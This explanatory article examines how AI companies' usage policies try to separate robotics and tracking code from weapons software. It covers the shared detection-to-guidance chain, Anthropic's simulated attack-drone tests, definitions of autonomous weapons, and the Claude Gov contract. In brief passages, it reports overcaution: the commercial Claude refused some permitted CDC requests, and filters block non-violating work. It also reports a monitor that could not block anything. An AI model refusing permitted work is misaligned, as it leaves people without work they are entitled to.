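# Separating general robotics and vision code from weapons software: can AI usage policies draw the line?

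## What software do civilian robots and autonomous weapons share?

Dual-use software has both civilian and military or otherwise harmful uses. Code that lets a machine find an object, follow it and move towards it is one of the clearest examples. Camera drones use such code to film athletes, warehouse robots to dock with shelves, and guided weapons to reach their targets. AI models can now write much of it on request. The usage policies that set out what customers may do with these models commonly forbid weapons work but allow robotics. Such a rule works only if weapons software differs from robotics software in some way that a person could notice by reading the code or the request for it. Whether it does depends on how these machines work.

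### The chain from camera to motor

A machine that follows an object runs a chain of functions, each using the output of the one before. In a small drone that films a cyclist, detection software searches each camera frame and marks the patch of pixels that probably shows a bicycle. Detection is the core of what engineers call perception, the software that turns sensor data into information about which objects are present and where they are. Tracking software then links the patch to the matching patch in the next frame, so that the drone stays with the same rider when another one overtakes. State estimation combines these image positions with readings from the drone's own motion sensors to estimate physical quantities, such as the rider's distance, speed and heading, and the uncertainty of each.

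Guidance sets the path, such as staying eight metres behind the rider and a little to the left. Control turns that path into motor commands many times a second and corrects for gusts. Engineers usually treat guidance, navigation and control as one field, which covers working out where a vehicle is, where it should go and what commands will take it there. Decision software chooses between courses of action, such as whether to keep filming or climb over a tree. Action is whatever the machine then does to the world around it.

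| Function | A civilian use | The military counterpart, in general terms |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A car's camera picks out pedestrians | A sensor picks out vehicles, ships or people |
| Tracking | A sports camera keeps one player in shot | A sensor keeps hold of one vehicle among several |
| State estimation | A ferry's collision-warning system estimates another ship's course | The weapon's software estimates where the target is and where it will be |
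| Guidance | A robot plans its approach to a charging dock | The software plans the weapon's path to the target |
| Control | A delivery drone stays level in wind | The weapon stays on its path |
| Decision | A warehouse robot stops when a worker steps in front of it | A person or a program selects a target and times the attack |
| Action | A gripper closes, or a winch lowers a parcel | The weapon fires, releases its load or detonates |

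The two columns describe the same engineering in different terms as far down as the row for control. *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), a set of tests by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, includes one in which an AI model had to write flight software for a simulated attack drone. A vehicle starts in view of the drone's camera, with a box around it in the first frame only. The software then has to recognise the vehicle in later frames, keep tracking it, work out where it is and where it is heading, and turn the result into steering commands. The drone filming the cyclist does all of this, and it often starts with a box too, because its owner typically draws one round the subject on a phone screen.

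The attack drone closes the distance to its target, while the camera drone keeps its distance. Civilian robots also close in on moving objects when they dock with a moving cart or land on a moving boat.

Armed forces have their own chain, the "kill chain", which Anthropic gives as "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". The early steps are largely detection, estimation and tracking under other names. The "target" and "engage" steps involve what armed forces call fire control, the functions that aim a weapon and decide or time its release. The resemblance to civilian robots mostly ends there. The closest civilian equivalent is probably the weeding robot, which already uses the logic of choosing an object of a given class and destroying it. It picks out weeds among the crops and burns or sprays them without a person approving each plant.

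### One update of a Kalman filter

The software in civilian robots and autonomous weapons overlaps most completely in state estimation. Many trackers use some form of the Kalman filter, a method the engineer Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960 for combining a prediction with a noisy measurement.

Suppose the drone's software predicts, from the frames so far, that the cyclist is now 10 metres along the road from some fixed point. The prediction has a variance of 4, which corresponds to a typical error of 2 metres. The camera then yields a measured position of 12 metres with a variance of 1, a typical error of 1 metre. The filter first computes the gain, which is the fraction of the disagreement between prediction and measurement that it will add to the prediction:

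gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 10 + 0.8 × (12 − 10) = 11.6 metres

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8

The new estimate is closer to the measurement because the measurement was more reliable. The new variance is smaller than both old ones because two independent readings together give more information than the better one alone. In fog, the camera might have a variance of 16. The gain would fall to 4/20, or 0.2, and the estimate would move only to 10.4 metres. Before the next frame arrives, the filter shifts its estimate forward using the rider's estimated speed, adds some variance for whatever the rider may do in the meantime, and runs the same three lines again.

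This calculation uses only two positions and two variances. None of these identifies the object as a cyclist, so the steps would be the same for a pallet, a calf or an army lorry. The calculation also doesn't include the drone's purpose, so the result is 11.6 metres whether the owner wants to shoot a holiday film or set off an explosive.

The settings of a filter give a slight clue to the object being tracked. An engineer has to choose how sharply the object may swerve or accelerate between frames, and a value that suits a pedestrian does not suit a speedboat. But the settings indicate only a range of motion, not the kind of object or the reason for tracking it. A cyclist going downhill and a lorry in traffic, for example, move at about the same speed. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 5, the most successful model at this task, wrote a Kalman filter for the target's motion in most of its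 trials. A reviewer who saw only that function would have no grounds for either objecting to it or clearing it.

### What can tie a program to a weapon

Evidence of what the software is for has to come from the material around the shared functions. Five features are most likely to provide it, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

A reviewer might first look at which objects the software recognises. A detector learns from labelled images, and labels that name particular models of tank or artillery piece suggest a military purpose. They do not establish that the program belongs in a weapon, because researchers who document wars from satellite images and teams that clear old munitions need similar detectors. Programs that use only the standard labels of general-purpose detectors, such as "person", "car" and "boat", are harder to classify because they could work equally well in a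 car or a weapon.

A link to a firing or release mechanism is stronger evidence of a weapon, because that is where civilian and military software diverge. But delivery drones release parcels, and rescue drones release life-rings. Anthropic points out that people have converted consumer quadcopters to carry and drop grenades. The command that opens the latch is the same for a parcel or a grenade. A command to a detonator is much harder to explain innocently, though quarries and avalanche-control teams do use detonators.

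Programs may also model how a munition flies or what it does when it reaches its target. The flight model could belong to a civilian program, since dropping water on a forest fire requires the same physics of a load falling in wind. A model of the munition's effects points much more clearly to a weapon. In one of Anthropic's tests, an AI model had to write software that releases a simulated payload over a target, and the scoring counted drops that fell within the approximate lethal radius of a grenade. Calculating the miss distance is ordinary geometry, but a threshold based on lethal radius only makes sense if the payload is a weapon.

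Test conditions can be equally strong evidence of a program's purpose, and reviewers might overlook them because they sit in separate files from the program. Anthropic made its drone tests harder by having the vehicle evade, painting it in drab and then camouflage colours, and parking decoys near it. A film crew has little reason to test its drone against decoys. Another test required the drone to reach its destination while its satellite navigation was failing or giving false positions. That condition is much weaker evidence, because robots lose satellite signals in tunnels and warehouses every day, and jamming in war zones also disrupts airliners and merchant ships.

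The remaining clue is the customer, who often isn't named in the code. A contract with a missile manufacturer would settle most doubts about whether a guidance program is for a weapon, but a contract with an army would not, because armies also buy software for lorries and storerooms. Someone building a weapon alone has no customer, and a company that writes software for farm drones may later sell the same program to a military buyer.

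Any one of these five features may have an innocent explanation, but a program with several of them usually does not. There is little doubt about the purpose of a program that recognises armoured vehicles, ignores decoys and commands a detonator. But a request for help with the tracker alone may contain none of the five features. Anthropic calls the underlying engineering dual-use. For that reason, it expects the classifiers it has introduced for weapons development, which are automated filters that label requests as permitted or prohibited, to be imperfect.

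### Three definitions of an autonomous weapon

Governments and humanitarian bodies have spent more than a decade trying to define autonomous weapons, and a company writing a usage policy might hope to borrow a definition from them. The most detailed official text is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. It defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" with no further action by an operator. This includes operator-supervised weapons, whose attacks an operator can watch and call off. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

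Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon may perform nearly every step from finding a target to hitting it. It may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, prioritize the ones the operator has selected, time its own fire and guide itself to them in the final phase. The operator must still decide which targets to engage.

That decision can depend on how people use a weapon as much as on what its software can do. The directive counts homing munitions that lock on to a target only after launch as semi-autonomous if they rely on the crew's tactics and procedures to maximize the chance that only the selected targets are within the seeker's reach when it switches on. On a plain reading, two crews could fire identical munitions with identical code and only one crew would be using a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons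 Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the American defence company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, but an operator makes the final decision on each engagement, and that procedure turns a potentially autonomous weapon into a semi-autonomous one. In a harder case from the same analysis, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation, which scatters before they arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for the separate tanks as targets that a person has already selected.

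The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Before the 2023 edition came out, the Washington think tank CSIS noted in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the earlier text neither prohibited them nor required a "human in the loop". The 2023 edition keeps that approach. Weapons must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some systems are exempt from this review, including supervised defences that protect bases and crewed vehicles against incoming attacks. The directive's wording may change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. In July 2026, Just Security described the 90-day period as still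 running, so the deadline is October 2026 at the latest.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, has a simpler and wider definition. Its 2021 position defines an autonomous weapon system as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. After a person switches it on, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a general profile of a target, so the user does not choose the exact object, place or moment of the attack. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, whereas the US directive excludes them by name. The Pentagon uses its definition to sort weapons for internal approval, while the ICRC wants international law to prohibit some autonomous weapons, including those that target people, and to restrict the rest.

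Some of the countries that would have to agree to such a law have been negotiating under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, while others have declined to. The treaty already restricts incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, and an expert group under it has been drafting a text. As of 2025, the draft characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that can identify or select a target and engage it without a human user intervening in those tasks. This wording is close to both the American and the ICRC versions, but countries had not yet agreed on it.

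The review conference of November 2026 could have turned the draft into the basis for treaty negotiations, but it agreed only to two more years of talks and left open whether the outcome will be binding. Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to the Reuters report *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (Farge, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night's drafting from the perspective of the treaty's supporters. At about two in the morning, the text still contained a commitment to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone. Any single country can block an agreement because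 decisions under the convention need consensus among its 128 parties (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). A treaty definition is therefore unlikely before 2028, and there may be none even then.

For a company answering a programmer's request, the differences between these texts matter less than the fact that all three define whole weapon systems, including their sensors, software and human role, rather than kinds of code. A tracking routine cannot be an autonomous weapon system by itself, because it has no warhead and the question of whether an operator intervenes applies only to the whole system. The US directive explicitly excludes unarmed platforms, however autonomous, and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The weeding robot selects and destroys its targets without further intervention, but it falls outside all three definitions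 because it is not a weapon. If its recognition and tracking code were installed on an armed drone, the code would become part of an autonomous weapon system. If an operator then picked each target, the system would become semi-autonomous, with no change to the tracking code in either case.

If a company adopted the Pentagon's definition and banned help with "autonomous weapons", its customers could still build a drone that does everything except choose its target. To ban that drone too, the company would have to ban help with "weapons", and the definitions of autonomy would not help it decide which programs that word covers.

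### Development use and runtime use

An AI model can contribute to such a machine in two ways. Development use means using the model to write or test software that later runs without it. Runtime use means using the model as part of a system while the system operates.

Anthropic's drone tests are development use. The model writes flight software, reads the record of a simulated flight, edits the software and tries again, but the software steers alone during the flight. A student who asks a chatbot for code that makes a wheeled robot follow its owner is doing the same thing on a smaller scale. In runtime use, a large model in a warehouse might turn a spoken instruction into a list of movements while the robot waits. Just Security cites a military example, which the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents process incoming information, plan actions in several steps and make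 proposals to commanders. Such an agent may run in a headquarters far from any weapon, and Just Security finds it unclear how it would fit the Pentagon's categories, which centre on the weapon itself.

The definitions of autonomous weapons depend on who selects the target once the weapon is active, and none of them mentions who or what wrote the software. A model used in development finishes its work before the weapon is activated. A rule against using a model "in" an autonomous weapon could therefore fail to cover using one to write the weapon's software, unless the rule explicitly includes development.

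When the company behind the model hosts it at runtime, the company receives the inputs as they arrive, perhaps camera images or lists of possible targets, and can cut off the service. When a customer uses the model in development, the company receives a conversation and some code. It has no further contact with the program once the customer has the finished version, and the program may be used next week or in five years, on any aircraft its owner chooses.

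Some cases are harder to classify. A model that rewrites a drone's flight software after every sortie, as Anthropic's test subjects did after every simulated launch, technically still counts as development use because the software flies the drone without the model. But if the sorties are real and an hour apart, the model seems to be a working part of the operation.

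## What do AI companies' usage policies forbid?

A model that rewrites a drone's software between sorties is hard to classify only under a rule that treats writing software differently from running it. The large AI companies' public rules mostly don't make that distinction, and they don't use governments' definitions either. Each company forbids weapons work in general, or violence in general, in its own words, and how much robotics code the ban covers depends heavily on that wording.

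### Five policies side by side

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November and OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) on 20 November. xAI, which makes the Grok models, now publishes its rules under the name SpaceXSI (2026), and the current version took effect on 14 August. Google last modified its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) on 17 December 2024.

The *Usage Policy* (2025) of the French developer Mistral AI took effect on 28 November 2025, but ConductAtlas (2026), a service that archives companies' terms, has a newer version dated 11 June 2026. Its *Change record* (2026) lists three edits from that month, none of them to the weapons clause. The list may be incomplete, because the newer version bans creating malware and the 2025 version has no such line. The discussion below relies on the 2025 wording.

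None of the five texts contains the phrase "autonomous weapon." The table lists each company's prohibitions that could apply to a conventional weapon.

| Company | Activity | Object | Purpose element | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Develop, produce, modify, design, test; operate software; arm a platform | Weapons, their components and software, armed drones and vehicles | Other systems count if "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force" | None in the weapons section; separate contracts for some governments |
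| OpenAI | Development, procurement, use | Weapons, including conventional ones | None | Case-by-case approval for specific partners |
| SpaceXSI | Harm, destroy | Human life, property; names only weapons of mass destruction | None | None for weapons |
| Google | Generate or distribute content | Violence; no mention of weapons | The content must facilitate violence | Education, science, art, documentary; substantial public benefit |
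| Mistral AI | Generate content | Weapons development, "military and warfare" | None; being "related to" the subject is enough | Products on customers' or partners' infrastructure; open models |

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict what customers do with their services, so whether a request is allowed depends on the project it belongs to, whereas Google and Mistral restrict what the model generates. Mistral restricts content by topic, and its phrase "related to", read literally, would forbid a pupil's essay on the Battle of Waterloo. Google's policy comes closer to restricting content by its effect.

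xAI's rules cover the use of its "Service or Outputs", and the second word matters for code. A tracker that Grok wrote in March is still an output when its owner mounts it on a weapon in October. A rule about using the service arguably stops applying once the customer has the file.

### Anthropic's weapons section

The weapons section of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has six items. Two concern explosives and biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and one concerns illegal arms deals and evading export controls. The other three matter for robotics code.

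The broadest policy bars customers from developing, producing, modifying, designing or testing weapons or any other system "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force". It expressly includes retrofitted hardware, such as a consumer quadcopter converted to drop grenades.

Another item bars customers from developing or operating software or components for testing or operating weapons. Anthropic gives targeting, fire control and engagement as examples. The item applies whether Claude writes a targeting program in advance or helps to pick targets while the weapon is in use. If the drone in the sortie example is armed, its owner breaks the rule under either classification.

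The third item forbids arming drones, vehicles and other unmanned or autonomous platforms, whatever their degree of autonomy. A remotely piloted drone with a gun breaches the rule as clearly as one that chooses its own targets, so Anthropic, unlike the Pentagon, does not need to ask whether an operator made the final decision.

Targeting, fire control and engagement come at the end of the chain from camera to motor. The examples do not include guidance, which comes earlier and which civilian robots also need. Anthropic evidently thinks the ban still covers guidance. According to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in The Verge, the company had found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons.

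But the policy gives little help in deciding when guidance code becomes a weapon's guidance code. It refers to the "weapons functionalities of weapons systems", which implies that weapons systems also have other functions. Refrigeration in a warship's galley is presumably one, and the ship's navigation may be another. A missile's navigation looks much more like a weapons functionality, even if the code is the same, because the missile's only job is to reach its target.

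Anthropic's usage policy restricts how customers use its products and does not categorically exclude any line of business, so working in the arms industry is not itself a breach. The policy permits a missile manufacturer to use Claude for payroll but prohibits a hobbyist from using it to arm a quadcopter.

### How one line became six

In June 2024, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) covered weapons in one line. It barred customers from designing, making, altering, marketing or distributing weapons, explosives, dangerous materials or any other system "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". The line did not mention software, components or drones.

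The September 2025 version kept the words about human life and added several items, which ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) reproduces. One covered "weaponization and delivery processes", which already came close to a ban on arming drones. The others covered evading controls on weapons, high-yield explosives and weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic gave no public reason for these additions when it announced the new version. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) explains changes to the rules on hacking, politics, policing and consumer products but does not mention weapons.

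Anthropic explained more in October 2026. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presents most of the changes as clarifications of existing rules, with new examples to match the longer and more independent work that Claude now does. It also attributes the update to misuse the company observed over the past year, including in weapons development. Cornelißen (2026), in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for German product teams, reports Anthropic's view that the changes mostly reflect what it already enforced. He warns that once a rule is explicit, a customer or a company's own lawyers can hold a team to it.

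"Clarification" fairly describes the software item, because anyone who wrote a fire-control program under the 2024 rules was arguably already designing part of a weapon. It describes the change in purpose less well. The catch-all for "other systems" used to cover those designed to harm people, and it now covers those designed to deliver destructive force against anything. Under the old text, Anthropic could have classed a drone that rams other drones or a charge that wrecks an unmanned radar station as a weapon, but the makers could have argued that neither was designed to harm people. Under the new text, that argument would no longer help them.

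The list has become narrower in one respect. The 2024 line covered marketing, so a shop that asked for a product page for a lawful hunting rifle would have broken it. The current section mentions only illegal sales and transfers.

### Whose design, and at what stage?

Because Anthropic includes retrofitted hardware, the words "designed to deliver lethal or destructive force" cover devices converted for that purpose as well as those manufactured for it. A quadcopter designed to film weddings, for example, meets the description once someone fits it with a grenade release.

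Software can change purpose without any visible conversion. Suppose a student publishes a tracker, written with Claude, for a robot that follows its owner, and a stranger then builds the code into a munition. The stranger, not the student, has designed something lethal, but breaks Anthropic's policy only by using Claude for some part of the work. Downloading the tracker does not make someone a user of Anthropic's products, so the policy does not bind them.

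Anthropic prohibits "using our products or services to" do certain things, which suggests the rule covers what the user is doing at the time of the request. On that reading, someone planning to build an attack drone breaks the rule with their first message, even if it asks only for tracking code. A company that makes farm drones can send the same message without breaking it, even if an army buys and arms its drones two years later.

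Users can apply this test because they know what they are building. The model receives the same request in both cases, so it has to treat them alike. A reviewer who reads the attack-drone conversation a month later will see that it went on to cover the release mechanism, and will interpret the first message differently. The user, the model and the reviewer therefore reach different results, though each has read the rule correctly.

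It is less clear whether the farm-drone company complies with the policy once the army is also a customer. If farmers and the army receive the same software and the company asks Claude to fix a fault in the tracker, the fix improves both a farm tool and a component of a weapon. The software item would cover the fix if the code is "for" the operation of weapons, but the policy doesn't specify how much of the purpose has to be military when code has two uses. Export-control law has dealt with that problem for decades, but the AI policies mostly don't address it.

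The catch-all is also grammatically ambiguous. The words about lethal or destructive force may limit only "other systems", or they may limit every item before them, including "dangerous materials". If they limit only "other systems", a chemist who tests an industrial solvent could be in breach. If they limit every item, the chemist is safe, but a quarry engineer is not, because quarry explosives are designed to be destructive. The weeding robot that burns thistles also delivers destructive force by design. The section's heading, "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", suggests that Anthropic does not mean to forbid the robot or the explosives, but a reader has to infer this.

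### A ban without a safe harbour

Some other sections of Anthropic's policy make that kind of inference unnecessary because they include a safe harbour, a clause stating that a named kind of use is allowed. The hacking section lets customers do security research and build security tools if they comply with the law and either own or operate the system, have the owner's authorisation, or work within an authorised programme for reporting flaws. The surveillance section has a safe harbour for tracking that people have agreed to and for several other uses, but the weapons section has none.

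An attack on a server and a test of the same server may use identical commands, but the hacking clause can distinguish them because the tester has permission and can show it. Permission can't draw the same distinction for weapons, because the target's owner doesn't consent to the strike. A government licence to make arms doesn't help either, under a policy that also bans lawful arms. That may be why Anthropic wrote no exception to its weapons ban, although it has not given a reason.

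The policy could still have listed related work that is permitted, such as unarmed drones, mine clearance or collision avoidance. Without a list, a cautious robotics company has to rely on the general statement that the policy excludes no industry, which doesn't establish what kinds of code are permitted.

Anthropic acknowledges that its real-time filters may block requests that do not violate its policy. Customers in cybersecurity and the life sciences can apply for adjusted filters through verification programmes, but the policy names no equivalent for robotics or defence engineering. If a weapons filter blocks a mine-clearance charity's requests about its detector, the charity can't cite a clause that permits the work or apply to a programme for an adjusted filter.

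### Following people without their consent

Anthropic's rules forbid some uses of vision code that involve no weapon. The surveillance section forbids customers to "target or track" a person or their property without that person's consent. This covers monitoring location, movements and biometrics, whether live or from data already collected. A separate item forbids building or improving tools for such surveillance.

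A camera drone is allowed to track and film a cyclist who has agreed to it, but using the same tracker to follow a neighbour without consent is prohibited. The code is identical in both cases, but the drone's owner can at least usually establish whether the person has consented.

The rules are less clear for robots that merely avoid people. A self-driving car tracks every pedestrian near its path without their consent, which the prohibition on monitoring a person's movements would cover if read alone. The exception for "aggregated or anonymized analysis" probably permits this, since the car has to detect that someone is about to step off the kerb but doesn't have to identify them. A shop camera that counts visitors is allowed for the same reason. The exception is much less likely to cover a system that recognises one shopper from camera to camera and records their route.

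The safe harbour does not mention missing persons, which is awkward for search and rescue because a lost hiker cannot consent to a drone's search. In 2024 Anthropic expressly allowed law enforcement organisations to analyse data to locate missing persons. It rewrote its law-enforcement rules in 2025 because the exceptions had confused people, but said the rewrite did not change what was allowed. The permission may therefore still exist, but the policy no longer states it.

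The surveillance section also lists "battlefield management" as an example of prohibited tracking, as it did in 2024. If military perception software plots enemy soldiers' movements on a commander's map but has no targeting or fire-control function, its author could argue that the weapons section doesn't cover it. The software would still break the tracking rule, because the soldiers haven't agreed to be tracked.

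Other companies have similar rules, but the differences matter for ordinary robotics. Google forbids content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" and makes no express exception for anonymous tracking, so its rule, taken literally, is stricter on a pedestrian tracker than Anthropic's. OpenAI forbids real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces and unauthorised monitoring of people's private information. A robot that follows the nearest person without recognising a face seems to do neither.

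### When the model moves a machine

Anthropic's 2026 policy also introduced requirements for robots that have nothing to do with weapons. They apply when hardware acts on the model's outputs without human approval and could injure someone. Anthropic lists six situations, from driving or flying where people may be present to controlling industrial processes. The requirements would cover a delivery drone, a warehouse arm that could drop a crate on someone, or a laser weeder whose beam exceeds eye-safe levels.

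Such a machine needs a qualified person who can observe it and stop it at any time. It must stop or hold a safe state when that person intervenes or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's services. Limits on speed, force or operating area must also work independently of the model. If Claude tells a warehouse robot to move at 5 metres per second and the safe limit is 1.5, the robot's own controller must enforce the limit.

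These requirements mostly cover runtime use. Anthropic excludes several cases, including equipment that only senses or reports and household devices whose worst failure is an inconvenience. It also excludes plans, code, waypoints and commands that a qualified person reviews before any equipment executes them. An engineer who uses Claude to write a docking routine and checks it before loading it on the robot therefore has no further duties under this part of the policy.

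The policy is less clear about a student who loads the routine without reading it. The requirements refer to connecting models to hardware, and their rule about lost connections makes no sense for a program that runs offline. Both points suggest that the requirements don't cover finished code. But Anthropic exempts code that someone has reviewed, which would be unnecessary if all finished code were already outside the requirements. The exemption implies that unreviewed code can count as an output that hardware acts on without approval. It is also unclear whether the student could qualify as the reviewer. For advice and decisions, the policy defines a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus any licence the law requires, but it does not repeat or adapt this definition for machines.

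The exclusion for reviewed code removes the duties to supervise and limit a robot, but it doesn't affect the weapons ban, which applies to all users and all uses. An arms engineer who reviews every line of a fire-control program still breaks the policy, and so does the owner of an armed robot with a reliable emergency stop. Anthropic includes a reminder of this directly below the list of physical actions.

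None of the other four companies has comparable rules for machines. OpenAI requires human review before customers automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including critical infrastructure and "product safety components". That could cover a robot's braking software, but it is much less specific than a requirement for an independent speed limit. SpaceXSI forbids high-stakes automated decisions that affect a person's safety, with no stated exception for human review. Its examples concern credit, jobs and medical care, but the rule would also seem to forbid letting Grok decide when a vehicle should brake.

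### OpenAI's single line

OpenAI forbids "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE", a ten-word phrase that covers what Anthropic covers in six items. CBRNE stands for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons.

OpenAI's rule covers more consumer purchases than Anthropic's section, which forbids buying weapons only when the purchase is illegal. Read literally, OpenAI's rule stops a hunter from asking ChatGPT to compare two lawful rifles, because that counts as weapons procurement. OpenAI surely doesn't mean to ban hunters, but the text has no exception for them.

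OpenAI's policy is vaguer for engineers than Anthropic's. Flight software for an attack drone is weapons development in the ordinary sense of the words, and test software for a gun turret probably is too. A tracker that will go into both farm drones and armed ones could be classified either way, and OpenAI provides no list of components or functions that would help decide. Anthropic's list settles the turret case but not the tracker.

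Before January 2024, OpenAI's policy was also broader because it excluded "military and warfare" as a category. OpenAI's changelog describes that month's revision only as making the policies clearer and giving "more service-specific guidance". Sumability's short news summary, *OpenAI Drops Ban on Using AI for National Security Purposes*, misleadingly states that the company also removed its ban on weapons development. In a later statement on national security, OpenAI wrote that its policies prohibited using the technology to harm people, destroy property or develop weapons. The saved copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) confirms that the ban had its present wording by October 2025.

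The revision still changed which dual-use code was allowed. The old rule prohibited mapping software for an army's unarmed drone because the customer was military. The revision removed that category, so the software became acceptable unless it counted as weapons development, and the decision depended more on the word "weapons", which the policy did not define. The 2026 policy partly restores the old barrier by requiring OpenAI's approval for national security uses, but OpenAI's principles for such partners do not categorically exclude targeting.

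OpenAI also has rules for how its models should behave, the best known of which is the public Model Spec. In a June 2026 reply to Amnesty International, OpenAI (2026) said its behaviour standards are designed to prevent models from facilitating critical harms such as violence and terrorism. Such standards give a model good grounds to refuse a request to plan an attack, but they help much less with a request to improve a Kalman filter, where no harm is visible and the question is whether the filter belongs to a weapon.

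### Google, xAI and Mistral

In February 2025 Google removed from its AI principles a 2018 pledge not to pursue weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose was to injure people. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, defended the revised principles by pointing to global competition and arguing that democracies should lead in AI.

The pledge concerned what Google itself would build or supply. Google's product rules for customers date from December 2024, when the pledge still stood, and did not mention weapons even then, so removing the pledge took nothing out of them. Using Gemini to write flight software for an attack drone would conflict with the ban on content that facilitates violence, and perhaps with the ban on facilitating illegal activity. The rules leave open whether an army's lawful use of force counts as "violence".

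Businesses that use Google's models through its cloud service have separate terms, whose wording suggests a narrower reading. A July 2025 version, since replaced, listed violence that can cause death or injury as an example of illegal activity (Google Cloud, 2025). A lawful arms manufacturer could argue that this did not cover its products. Google also reserves the right to make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harms. A defence company could argue that it qualifies, and the test gives reviewers very little guidance for deciding.

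xAI's approach leaves the most room for conventional weapons. It forbids the development of biological and chemical weapons and weapons of mass destruction, and the same wording appeared in xAI's policy of January 2025. Guided missiles and armed drones are not on the list. The company would have to rely on its bans on critically harming human life and destroying property. Those clearly cover an attack. It is less clear that they cover the design work for a weapon that nobody has fired, especially since xAI saw a need to mention development separately for weapons of mass destruction.

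Mistral's policy is the most restrictive, at least as written. It prohibits both weapons development and "military and warfare", the same two phrases OpenAI's policy used before 2024, so it would rule out work on an army's mapping drone as well as its missiles. It also prohibits managing or operating critical infrastructure in energy, transport and water. Read literally, this could stop an engineer from using Mistral's chatbot to improve a railway's obstacle detector.

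But the policy applies only to products on Mistral's own platform, not to models that customers run on their own infrastructure or to the company's open models, which have separate licences. According to SpaceWar, Mistral earns between 10 and 15 percent of its revenue from defence and has active contracts for the armed forces of France, Singapore and Luxembourg. The same report describes smaller Mistral models as candidates for use inside weapons systems and drones. An engineer at a drone company could be breaking the policy by asking for a tracker on Mistral's website, but the policy would not apply if the engineer made the same request to a Mistral model running on the drone company's own server.

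## Do the rules change when the customer is a government?

A drone company can get round Mistral's policy by running a model on its own server. A government can also negotiate different rules with the developer. Under its usage policy, Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal powers, if it judges that the adapted restrictions and its safeguards limit the potential harms well enough.

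The clause does not exclude the weapons section. A fire-control routine that breaks the policy when a hobbyist asks for it could therefore be acceptable for a defence ministry, even though the code is identical. Whether it is allowed depends on who the customer is and on Anthropic's judgement of the risk.

### What Anthropic relaxed for the Pentagon

The fullest public account of such a contract is in a lawsuit ruling, the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). According to the order, the Pentagon (which the administration now calls the Department of War) has used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national security work, since March 2025. By January 2026, the companies that supplied Claude Gov to the Pentagon had agreed to a looser usage policy. It permitted foreign-intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations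 and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In later negotiations Anthropic offered to drop most of the remaining restrictions but not those two. The prohibition on autonomous warfare is much narrower than the public ban, which covers any armed drone, regardless of who picks its targets. Under the terms Anthropic was ready to sign, Claude could apparently have written missile guidance software if an operator chose the target. Which military software was allowed would have depended on the distinction between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, which the public policy can ignore.

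A government customer also needs a model that will do what its contract allows. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public-health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the government and its partners to make the model usable for the agency's mission. A weapons laboratory using the commercial version could likewise find that the model refuses work its contract permits.

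The difficulty with Claude Gov is the reverse, because Anthropic cannot check whether the military keeps to the contract. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits on Pentagon use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the prompts, or alter the model or shut it down after delivery. A monitor in Claude Gov gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg News that he did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

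### Two refusals and a blacklisting

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the Pentagon wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic insisted on its two exceptions. On 9 January 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include similar language.

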